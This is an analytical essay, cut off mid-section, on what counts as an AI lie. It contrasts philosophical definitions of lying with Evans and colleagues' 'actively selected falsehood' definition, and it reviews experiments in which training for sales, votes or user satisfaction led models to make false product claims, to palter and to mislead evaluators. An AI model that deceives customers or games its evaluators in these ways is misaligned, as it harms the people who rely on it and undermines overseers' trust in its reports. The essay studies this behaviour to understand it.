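# AI lies as actively selected falsehoods, and why truthfulness is a different standard from honesty

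## How do people define lying, and why is an AI system a different kind of speaker?

A lie is usually understood as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive someone. Chatbots and other AI systems built on language models also make false statements, but researchers disagree about whether these systems believe or intend anything, so it is unclear when the word "lie" applies to them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes setting aside the question of belief. It defines an AI lie by how the system came to select the false statement and whom the statement benefits. It would also hold AI systems to truthfulness (stating only what is true) and not just honesty (stating only what one believes). Both proposals differ from how people ordinarily judge each other's statements.

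Suppose a product failed its safety test. A salesman who has read the report tells a customer that the product passed, and he is lying. A second salesman tells another customer the same thing because his manager gave him the report for a different product. He is wrong, and perhaps careless, but few people would call him a liar. A language model tells a third customer the same thing in a chat window. If the three customers trust what they are told, they all end up with the same false belief and the same unsafe product. We can tell the two salesmen apart by asking what each of them believed, but it is much less clear what to ask about the chatbot.

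### The human definition

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying. Most discussion starts from the one that James Mahon calls traditional in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). It has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to take it as true.

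Lying requires a statement, made in words or other conventional signs. A nod or a message in Morse code counts as a statement, but a fake smile or a wedding ring worn by an unmarried person does not. A salesman who only withholds a test report has not lied, though he may have deceived his customer.

The speaker must also believe that the statement is false, so the mistaken salesman is not lying. Some philosophers find this condition too strict. Thomas Carson requires only that the speaker does not believe the statement is true, or thinks it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that people also lie when they assert something without qualification about a matter on which they have no view. On their view, a salesman who never opened the report and tells customers what they like to hear is lying too.

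Next, the speaker must address someone they believe to be a person who can understand. On the traditional account, nobody can lie to a goldfish or a robot, though a person can lie to a bank by typing false answers into its cash machine. Finally, the speaker must intend the addressee to believe the statement, which distinguishes lies from jokes, novels and irony. The statement is still a lie if the addressee doesn't believe it, as when a customer sees through a salesman.

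On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief. Deception is therefore narrower than lying, because an attempt that convinces nobody doesn't count, but also broader, because it can be done by any means, including true statements. In one standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and most of them do not count it as a lie, because Mary believes what she says. The salesman would be paltering if he answered a question about the safety test by accurately listing the other tests that the product passed.

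Philosophers dispute whether a lie has to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but says he is in the cemetery. By chance, the guards find Gris there and arrest him. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true. Some philosophers, including Carson, also require a lie to be false, though Carson is willing to drop that condition. The dispute matters little for human speakers, because whether they lied depends mostly on what they believed. But a definition of lying for AI systems that drops the belief condition can hardly drop falsity as well, so Evans and colleagues count only false statements as AI lies.

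The longer dispute is about intent to deceive. Its test case is the bald-faced lie, a statement that everyone present knows is false. Carson describes a guilty student who tells the dean that he did not cheat. The student does not care whether the dean believes him, because the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson also describes a witness who fears the defendant and testifies falsely against overwhelming evidence, without wanting anyone to believe him. If both are lying, lying does not require intent to deceive. Carson argues instead that a liar guarantees, openly or implicitly, the truth of something he does not believe. Andreas Stokke argues that a liar proposes something he disbelieves as common ground for the conversation.

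Defenders of the traditional view reply that the student and the witness do intend to deceive, or that a statement made under threat is not a real assertion. The second reply applies to the witness but hardly to the student, who is not coerced and wants his denial to stand. Carson's view also faces a difficulty, because it is hard to see how anyone can vouch for a sentence that the listener already knows is false. Don Fallis, in *Lying and Deception* (2010), considers the possibility that the standard definition may still capture the kind of lie that philosophers mainly care about, even if it excludes some lies.

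Settling this dispute would help less with AI systems than one might hope, because dropping the intent requirement still leaves a requirement about belief. All seventeen numbered definitions of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refer to what the speaker believes or fails to believe. The entry does mention one different proposal, that lying is any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or to deprive them of true information. That definition would not require the speaker to have a mind, but it would make merely withholding information a form of lying.

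### How a language model comes to say something

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model on vast amounts of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. The model learns to imitate what people would write in a given context.

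Imitating human text can lead an AI system to a distinct kind of falsehood. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Evans and colleagues also asked it where the closest supermarket was, and it said the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That answer may be true for some Americans, but it was false for the researchers, who were in Oxford.

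Developers can then use feedback to adjust the model. The model generates a text, sometimes departing from the wording that seems best so far. The text receives a reward signal, such as a paid evaluator's rating or a customer's click or purchase. Training makes high-scoring kinds of text more probable, and the cycle repeats. Unlike pure imitation, this process can lead a model to strategies that no human writer used.

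The third influence is the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. A company that deploys a chatbot usually includes instructions about the product, the tone and the role to play. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe a view that has become more common among researchers. On this view, later training and the company's instructions shape the character of a helpful assistant, and by default the model works by predicting what this character would do.

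So the chatbot's sentence about the safety test could have several causes. The model may have imitated product descriptions on the web, which often contain such sentences. Feedback from sales may have made reassuring answers more likely. The company may have pasted the wrong test report into the prompt. Or it may have told the chatbot to claim a pass regardless of what the report said. A person is plainly lying only in the last case, but the customer sees the same words in every case.

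### Belief, intent and the identity of the speaker

Even the requirement that a lie be a statement assumes something about the speaker's mind. On a common definition, which Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave in 1977, making a statement involves a belief about what one's words standardly express and an intention that the listener recognise this use. Whether chatbots meet any such requirement is disputed. At one extreme, *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that the words mean anything, but concedes that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. *Chatting with Bots*, by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, finds good arguments on both sides and proposes an intermediate category of "proto-assertion". Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, thinks that machine utterances satisfy different accounts of assertion to different degrees. The first paper's concession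 is the important one for the customer, because if people can learn from a chatbot's words, they can presumably also form false beliefs from them.

There is now some evidence about AI systems' beliefs. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought it was unclear what beliefs, if any, GPT-3 could be said to have, but they expected that describing AI systems as having beliefs would become useful as the systems improved. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of confidence that something is true, and ask whether this number predicts what the model will do. They took 500 cases in each of three fields: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher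 average. For each case, they gave the model 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet.

With a flexible enough formula, a single number could fit any behaviour whatever. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only simple links between belief and action. For a yes-or-no decision a, the link is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α and β are constants that the researchers estimate for each kind of request. They inferred z from a model's probability answers and predicted its decisions, and then did the reverse. For highly capable models the predictions put the responses in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse.

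This is good evidence that a capable model answers as if it held a belief when someone asks it to judge a yes-or-no question. But a buyer needs to know whether the chatbot's sales talk departs from that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a language model "believes" changes easily with context, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. So a tester who recreates the sales conversation to find out what the chatbot believed may get a different belief, or an answer given in a role.

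Looking inside the network doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs either. Researchers have built probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell whether a sentence is true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts an objection from the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that such information amounts to a belief only if the system uses it to produce fitting behaviour. Later experiments tried to show that models do use it this way.

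Intent is harder still, and Williams and colleagues consider it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have intentions in the relevant sense. Evans and colleagues describe how a falsehood can arise without any intent. In their example, a company uses feedback to train a system to get more clicks and never considers that deceptive text might get them. The system may barely understand what it means for a sentence to be true. It only needs to be able to generate plausible falsehoods and generalise about which sentences score well. Evans and colleagues add that the company would probably notice in practice, but might then have little incentive to fix a system that performs well.

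Another question is who is speaking. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI Assertion*, discuss the possibility that an AI system makes assertions on behalf of the people who use it, much as a spokesperson talks for a firm. The shop would then be the speaker. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that most researchers assign responsibility to a chatbot's owners in a similar way, but objects that people cannot make sense of their conversations with chatbots without attributing the words to the chatbots themselves. Evans and colleagues observe that if a spokesperson sincerely repeats what other staff know to be false, one might say that the company lied although she did not. They expect AI systems with many entangled parts to raise a worse form of this problem.

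If the words are attributed to the machine, there is still the question of whose belief is at stake. Beckmann and Butlin prefer either the model as it runs in a single conversation or the persona it adopts, and leave the choice between them open. The model as a whole is a weaker candidate because it behaves too differently from one conversation to the next to have one coherent outlook. So is the hardware, since servers in New York, Texas and California may each process part of the same conversation while also processing many others. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds some evidence from the internal features of one model, Gemma. Four role-play characters kept a substantial part of the default assistant's features, whereas plain story-writing did not. A chatbot playing a salesman may thus be less of a separate speaker than a salesman in a novel, though four characters in one model are limited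 evidence.

### Why the question seemed pressing

Evans and colleagues wrote when AI-produced text was relatively rare. GPT-3 often stated falsehoods, but these did little damage because most users knew not to rely on it and its errors were seldom both believable and important. The researchers expected both protections to weaken as systems improved.

Evans and colleagues were also concerned about scale. A human author can either reach millions of readers with one text or adapt what he says to one listener, but a small group using an AI system could do both at once by starting millions of personalised conversations. The system could learn what would persuade each user. It could also tell the truth to people who know a subject and falsehoods to people who don't, so that those best able to expose the falsehoods would never see them. If a firm wants a thousand salesmen to lie, any of them may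 report it, whereas a firm using a chatbot needs only a platform, the software and enough computing power. Evans and colleagues acknowledge, however, that chatbot users can question a dubious claim and follow it up, which readers of an advertisement cannot do.

None of these harms depends on whether the system believed what it said. The customer who bought the unsafe product is just as badly off whether the chatbot had a true belief about the test, a false one, or none. Evans and colleagues therefore wanted a definition of AI lying that people could apply without first settling what, if anything, goes on in the system's mind.

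## What is an actively selected falsehood?

To decide whether the chatbot lied about the safety test, Evans and colleagues would ask how it came to produce that sentence rather than another. They define an AI lie as a false statement that some process has strongly selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true. The word "strongly" appears only in the fuller definition in their text, not in their table of definitions. It matters because almost everything an AI system says results from some selection, even if only the sampling of the next token.

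### The parts of the definition

Only a false statement can be an AI lie. Evans and colleagues take a common-sense view of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. They would also like AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they think this aim is too vague for a precise standard. A chatbot that sells the unsafe product by listing the other tests the product passed has therefore not lied, even if training on sales taught it to do that.

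Requiring falsity avoids a problem in some theories of animal deception. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis discuss an influential formula by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, under which a signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically, it raises the probability of something false, and it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. In one of Skyrms's games, a female animal is terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, with equal probability, and a male must decide where to mate with her. Suppose an amphibious female signals, in effect, that she is either terrestrial or amphibious. This is true, but it raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. The male takes her to the beach, where her payoff is 10 and his is 8. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, where her payoff is 2 and his is 10.

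Skyrms's formula classifies the female's signal as deception. Fallis and Lewis object that the formula counts many non-deceptive signals as deceptive. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, similarly argues that it classifies some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. An AI system that gave the female's answer would not be lying by Evans and colleagues' definition, because the answer is true.

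The false statement must also result from selection. A system could continue a conversation in many coherent ways, and selection is whatever favours some of them over others. A sales system, for example, may favour statements it rates as likely to lead to a sale.

Benefit to the speaker replaces the intention that the human definition requires. Biologists have long made the same substitution. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another kind of firefly and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, though few people would say a firefly has intentions about what its prey believes. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) require any acceptable account to distinguish deception from a mistake. According to Fallis and Lewis, benefit can distinguish the two. If the sender gains by misleading others, natural selection reinforces the misleading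 signal, so the receiver is not misled by accident. Training a chatbot on sales could reinforce its false statements in much the same way.

The last part of the definition is that there is little or no pressure towards truth. Suppose two shops train their chatbots to increase sales, but one also has staff check its chatbot's claims and penalise false ones. If that chatbot still says something false about the safety test, it has made an error that the checks missed, whereas the other chatbot may be lying when it produces the same sentence. Without this condition, the definition would cover far too much, because companies select nearly all commercial chatbots partly for their own benefit. But "little or no" is vague, and a shop could add a token check to avoid meeting the definition.

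### Selection power

Evans and colleagues sort AI statements by whether they are true and by how much strategic selection power is behind them. A system with little selection power mostly makes statements, true or false, that aren't very useful to anyone. A system with a lot of it can produce true statements that are very useful to its audience, or lies, which are false statements that serve the speaker.

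They place the danger there because they expect that as systems improve, people will trust them more and the systems will get better at finding believable falsehoods. A customer who has received a hundred accurate answers from a chatbot has little reason to doubt the next one, and if that answer is false, the chatbot may be giving it because it helps sell something. A system could make fewer false statements than its predecessor and do more harm with them, so counting errors would be misleading.

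Evans and colleagues admit that their diagram leaves out the fact that selection power and truth tend to go together. True information is often useful, so a system that selects for sales will usually favor accurate delivery dates, which sell better than invented ones. Evans and colleagues claim only that selected falsehoods can outperform the truth in many situations.

The typology also makes unselected falsehoods look safer than they are. A wrong drug dose can kill a patient even if the chatbot produced the number more or less at random. That weakens the case for worrying only about lies, and the standard Evans and colleagues propose also covers careless falsehoods.

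### A counterfactual test

It is hard to tell from a single false sentence whether it was selected because it benefits the speaker. In a footnote, Evans and colleagues suggest a more precise definition, based on what the speaker would have said in other circumstances. We imagine many nearby possible worlds in which the facts are different, or in which the speaker or the developer had learned different things beforehand. A falsehood is a lie if, across these worlds, what the speaker says correlates very strongly with what benefits the speaker and very little with the facts.

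Suppose the claim is that the product passed its safety test, and that this is true in 50 of 100 imagined worlds. In 50 worlds the shop earns more if the customer believes that the product passed, and in the other 50 it earns more if the customer believes that it failed, perhaps because the shop makes a bigger profit on a rival product. Whether the product passed and which belief earns the shop more vary independently, so each of the four combinations occurs in 25 worlds. With even splits like these, the correlation between two things is the number of worlds in which they match minus the number in which they don't, divided by 100.

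| What the chatbot says | Correlation with what pays | Correlation with the truth | False statements | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever pays | 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Whatever is true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Passed" or "failed" at random | about 0 | about 0 | about 50 | 0 |
| What pays in 70% of worlds, the truth in the rest | 0.7 | 0.3 | 35 | depends on the threshold |

The chatbot that says whatever benefits it and the one that speaks at random are wrong equally often. Counting false statements would not distinguish them, even though only the first chatbot's false statements are lies.

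In the 50 worlds where the truth pays, the mixed chatbot tells the truth whichever rule it follows. In the other 50, it says what pays in 35 and tells the truth in 15. So it matches what pays in 85 worlds and the truth in 65, which gives correlations of (85 − 15)/100 = 0.7 and (65 − 35)/100 = 0.3. The test doesn't settle whether its 35 false statements are lies, because Evans and colleagues give no threshold for "very strongly" or "very little". If the chatbot followed the rule of saying what pays in 95% of worlds, most people applying the test would call its false statements lies, and at 20% they probably would not. Lying becomes a matter of degree, which it usually isn't for a human speaker, who either believes the statement or does not.

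People show weak versions of the same pattern. Someone with a self-serving bias may sincerely overestimate his own contribution to a project, and would have judged it differently if the credit had gone to someone else. Evans and colleagues do not want to call all such cases lying, but they extend the word to AI systems because they think such systems may show the tendency much more strongly.

The test also doesn't count half of the payoff-driven chatbot's statements as lies. In 50 worlds its statement is true, and a true statement is not an AI lie even if the chatbot chose it only for the payoff. The traditional human definition can count a true statement as a lie, as it does for Sartre's prisoner, who lied by saying something that happened to be true. Still, a customer who knew how the chatbot chose its statements would learn nothing from them, even the true ones, because the product passed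 in only 25 of the 50 worlds where the chatbot says "passed".

The footnote's wording gives the wrong result when telling the truth is usually profitable. Suppose that the truth is profitable in 90 of the 100 worlds, and the chatbot still says whatever is profitable. It now matches the truth in 90 worlds, a correlation of 0.8. Its ten false statements would not count as lies under the footnote, because what it says correlates strongly with the facts. Yet the chatbot favours truth no more than before. A better version of the test would hold constant what is profitable and vary only the facts. This chatbot's answer would then never change, which would show that it is indifferent to the truth.

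The result also depends on which worlds the test uses. The mixed chatbot might say what pays only when it discusses expensive products and tell the truth about everything else. The correlation between its statements and what pays is 0.7 across all products, but 1 among expensive products alone. Evans and colleagues mention elsewhere a person who is extremely truthful in order to win trust and then tells one high-stakes lie. The test would miss that lie if it averaged over everything she ever said. It therefore has to use worlds close to the statement being tested, but the footnote does not specify how close.

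### Whose benefit counts?

Evans and colleagues refer to the speaker's benefit but do not settle who the speaker is. They distinguish the developer who builds an AI system from the principal who decides where to use it and may set its objectives. They sometimes describe systems as furthering their own ends, but several of their examples, such as adverts that produce sales and headlines that attract clicks, mainly benefit a company.

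On one view, a statement benefits an AI system if it earns reward, because training makes rewarded statements more common, somewhat as natural selection spreads genes. The system doesn't need welfare or desires to benefit in this sense. Biologists also allow the benefit to go to something other than the individual that sends the signal. Fallis and Lewis accept a broad notion of benefit that includes cases where an animal loses by deceiving but its relatives gain enough to make up for it, because its genes still benefit.

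A definition of lying that counts only benefits to the principal seems too narrow, even though the principal seems the natural beneficiary when a shop's chatbot says something false. Suppose the developer has trained the chatbot to steer customers towards the developer's own products, and it falsely tells them that the shop's product failed its test. The shop, which is the principal, loses a sale, so the definition would not count this as a lie.

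The beneficiary may also be an outsider. In a call for research on truthful systems, Owain Evans notes that adversaries could tamper with training data to make a model state a particular falsehood. A rival manufacturer might do this to the shop's chatbot, and neither the shop nor the developer would gain.

Artiga and Paternotte, who write about biology and not chatbots, argue that something is deceptive if its function is to cause a misinformed state, whether or not it benefits the deceiver or harms the target. If we apply their idea to AI lies, we can ask what effect a statement was there to produce and leave open who benefits from it.

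This reading easily covers both the developer and the rival manufacturer, but it makes the benefit condition almost redundant. Any false statement would be a lie if a process strongly selected it for some effect without regard to truth. That includes a chatbot's false reassurance that a haircut looks good, even if the developer selected such answers purely to make users feel better. This result is tolerable, since the reassurance would be a white lie and people call those lies too. The planted claim is a more awkward case, because it seems more natural to say that the rival manufacturer lied through the chatbot than that the chatbot lied.

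### Where selection happens

Selection during training can end long before the AI makes the statement. A chatbot that learned from last year's sales may have no access to today's sales figures. When it tells a customer that the product passed, it is repeating the kind of sentence that led to sales last year, and it may not be weighing up anything.

Changing today's profits would therefore not change what such a chatbot says. To apply the counterfactual test, we have to ask what it would say if training had rewarded different statements. The only direct way to find out is to train another copy with different rewards, which can be expensive.

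A system can also select among finished drafts. Suppose that a model includes the false claim about the safety test in one draft out of ten. If the chatbot sends its first draft, 10% of customers see the claim. Suppose instead that it writes 16 drafts, a second program sends the one with the highest predicted sales, and drafts with the false claim always rank above those without it. Then about 81% of customers see the claim, because the probability that at least one draft contains it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶. The model is the same in both cases, so an inspector who examined only the model would miss most of the selection. This kind of selection is easier to test for than selection during training, because one can replace the second program and see whether the false claims become rarer.

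A system may also plan within a conversation. It might predict how a customer would react to several possible answers and give the one most likely to lead to a sale. This comes closest to what a lying salesman does. Researchers can test for it by changing what the system stands to gain and checking whether its statements change. Games with fixed payoffs are useful for this. Taylor and Bergen (2025) use simple games similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma to study whether language models deceive without being told to.

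Companies can also select in cruder ways. A shop might try two chatbots for a month and keep the one that sells more, without knowing that it sells more because it says false things about safety. Any of these processes can favour falsehoods, so a model carefully trained for truth could still become part of a lying system once the shop added its own ranking program.

### Fiction, role-play and copied misconceptions

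Fiction is a hard case for a definition that ignores intent. A chatbot's short story contains many sentences that are literally false. Its developer may have selected for stories that readers enjoy, and nobody will have trained it to make them true. Evans and colleagues argue that if the chatbot first says it is going to tell a story, the sentences that follow don't meet the falsity condition, because they are not false in that context. The announcement would not normally excuse a falsehood a week later, when the user would assume that the story was over.

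Role-play works the same way as long as the user knows about it. If someone asks a chatbot to play a dishonest salesman so that he can practise spotting tricks, the salesman's claims are part of a game he set up himself. But if a shop instructs its chatbot to play a satisfied customer called Dave who has used the product for years, the people talking to Dave don't know that he is a character. In their context, his claim to have used the product is false. If the shop chose the role because it increases sales, and nothing required the claim to be true, the claim is an AI lie.

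Falsehoods that a model produces because someone asked for them can be harder to classify. Owain Evans calls these "obedient" falsehoods. In his example, the prompt gives the ungrammatical and false sentence "Berlin are the capital of France" and asks for a grammatical sentence with the same meaning. A model that does this correctly writes something false, but it is hardly lying to the person who set the task, because that person has just described the original sentence as false. If that person then copies the answer into a school quiz without the prompt, the pupils will read a false statement about France, but the person who copied it is responsible for any deception.

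GPT-3's claim that broken mirrors bring bad luck is different because the model copied it from human writing, and no one had asked for a falsehood or set up a story. Owain Evans distinguishes such imitative falsehoods from hallucinations, which he describes as typical of models that fail to match their training text. GPT-3's answer did match its training text, so Evans and colleagues expected larger models trained in the same way to keep making such mistakes, even as they got better at arithmetic.

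On the selection definition, neither kind is normally a lie. GPT-3 would have said the same thing about mirrors whether or not anyone profited from it. But later training can change whether the same sentence counts as a lie. If a developer trains a model on users' approval, and users like hearing familiar superstitions, the claim about the mirror may survive because it pleases them, and it begins to look like a lie. If the developer instead pays evaluators to reward true answers, and they happen to believe the superstition, the training still pushes towards truth but fails in this case, and the false answer is a mistake the model has learned from the evaluators.

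## Does optimising AI systems for success make them select falsehoods?

A shop can end up with a chatbot that makes false safety claims even if nobody there wants one. Suppose the chatbot writes two pitches for each product, customers choose the one they prefer, and the shop trains the chatbot to write more like the winners. At the start, 1% of the pitches falsely say that the product passed its safety test, and these win 60% of the time against pitches without the claim.

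Let p be the share of pitches that make the claim, and w how often such a pitch beats one without it. The share among the winners is then

p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

The first term covers contests where both pitches make the claim, and the second covers contests where only one does. With these numbers, the share rises from 1% to almost 1.2%. If the trained model makes the claim exactly as often as the winning pitches did, and the shop repeats the process, the share reaches about 6% after ten rounds and 29% after twenty.

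If customers usually realise the claim is false, w falls below 50% and the same process makes the claim rarer. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the audience can check what it reads. A false claim can also spread without winning any customers itself, for example if the pitches that make it happen to be livelier and customers like lively pitches. In that case, the process selects for liveliness and only fails to remove the falsehood. To tell whether a claim was selected, we need to know whether it helps the model win and whether the model would still make it if the facts were different.

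### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried a version of this process in three simulated markets. The paper is in the 2026 listings of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. El and Zou trained two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote a one-paragraph sales pitch from the Amazon description of an electronics product, a short election speech from a congressional candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

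Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, played the audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote some thoughts about them and picked one. The characters chose based on the messages alone, so they could reject a false claim only if it sounded wrong.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to make the message that most of the audience preferred more probable, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other message. In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each character had thought of the two messages, because such comments can show which part of a message worked as well as which message won.

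A third model, GPT-4o, then judged the messages. For sales, it assessed whether a pitch involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. For the other two tasks, El and Zou counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source text. This measure would flag a correct figure that the model that wrote the message had learned elsewhere, and would miss a false claim that contained no figures.

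In El and Zou's headline results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains measure how far the trained model's win rate exceeded an even split. For example, when the trained and untrained models competed for the same simulated customers, the trained model won 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points above even. The sales and election results also combine figures from different training runs, so it is better to look at the runs separately.

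| Task | Model and training method | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
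| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The absolute rates are low. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 to about 27 flagged pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou had GPT-4o judge each set of pitches three times. It flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's, so most of the increase comes from one unusually low count for the untrained model. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much more reliable, because the number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to about 49 and all three runs showed a large increase.

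El and Zou checked the judge against human annotations of 20 examples for each question. On sales pitches, the judge matched the annotations in 18 cases and cleared all ten acceptable pitches. But ten pitches are too few to show that the judge is accurate enough to measure rates this low. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable pitch in 50 would still clear all ten about 80% of the time, and its mistakes alone would produce a rate of about 2%.

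Every prompt included an instruction to stay true to the source text. El and Zou conclude that falsehoods can increase even when models have explicit instructions to be truthful, and the social media result for Qwen supports this. But they did not train any models without the instruction, so their experiment doesn't show whether it prevented many falsehoods or almost none.

The audience also mattered. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Training improved win rates about as much as before, or more. Sales misrepresentation still rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. On social media, disinformation fell in three of the four training runs, so models could evidently win over this audience without inventing more numbers.

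El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is close to the result with simulated customers. This is decent evidence that what persuades the simulated audience also persuades people. It doesn't show whether false claims persuaded them, and the participants were not spending their own money. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalise a model for making things up.

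It is doubtful that most of the flagged messages are AI lies on the selection definition. The training did select for the speaker's success, and the audience had no way to push the models towards truth. But some flagged claims may not be false. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model says that a watch case is made of silicone. The product description doesn't mention this, but it may well be true.

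It is also unclear whether the false claims helped the models win, because El and Zou do not report whether pitches with a flagged claim beat pitches without one. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly won more often, and Llama's social media posts won more often while containing fewer invented numbers. Qwen's posts are the best candidates for AI lies, because they won more often and contained more invented numbers. But nobody changed the facts in the news articles to test whether Qwen would have posted the same numbers anyway.

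### What happens when the facts change

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did change the facts in *Machine Bullshit*. They use "bullshit" for statements made with indifference to the truth. In their experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The customer can see only the prices and asks about a particular feature, such as a certain type of television screen. The chatbot can see a list of each product's features. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 such scenarios. In one, the cheapest product has the feature the customer wants. In another it lacks the feature, and in the third the list has no information about it.

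They compared two Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model usually learns to predict people's ratings and supplies the reward. Here the training rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the chatbot said that the product had the feature, as judged by another language model that read each answer.

| What the chatbot's list said | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
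|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training, Llama-3-8b told about two thirds of customers that the product had a feature when its own list showed that it didn't. These statements are false, and the increase is too large to be explained by a few errors by the judge. Claims about features the list didn't mention are different, because some of them could be true.

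In an equal mix of cases where the product had the feature and cases where it lacked it, the correlation between the facts and a positive claim by Llama-3-8b fell from about 0.76 before training to about 0.40 afterwards. The model was still more likely to say yes when that was the right answer, but it now said yes most of the time whether or not the product had the feature.

The training seems to have made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than mainly confusing them about the products. Liang and colleagues base this conclusion on multiple-choice questions they also asked the models about the same facts, treating the probabilities of the answers as a measure of belief. The training weakened the link between these answers and what the models told customers.

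Of the experiments on feedback training discussed here, this one comes closest to showing AI lies. Rewarding satisfaction in training greatly changed what the same kind of model said, and its claim usually stayed the same when the facts changed from good to bad. The counterfactual test was incomplete, though, because Liang and colleagues changed the facts but not what pleased the customer. We therefore don't know whether the model would have started giving bad news if customers had rewarded it. A correlation of 0.40 with the facts is also hard to describe as "very little", which is what the definition requires. I would still count most of the false claims about missing features as AI lies, because the reward, as described, put almost no weight on whether the customer later found the claim to be true.

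Customers in this experiment were happier with the trained model's advice, even though it was worse. More than 80% of its answers got the top satisfaction rating, yet they contained more unsupported claims and more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each reduced the value that customers got from their decisions. An unsupported claim reduced it by about the same amount before and after training, but the reduction from a palter nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale. The selection definition doesn't cover the harm from paltering, because palters are true.

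The judgements about paltering are less certain than those about product features. The AI judge matched the majority view of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but the raters often disagreed about what counted as paltering.

### Convincing the people who check

Customers who want to be pleased are easy to persuade, but an earlier experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used evaluators who were trying to find the right answer. One model, based on Llama-2-7B, answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another model wrote computer programs.

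Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the questions. One imitated the judgments of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit. The other imitated the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The reward for the programs depended on passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

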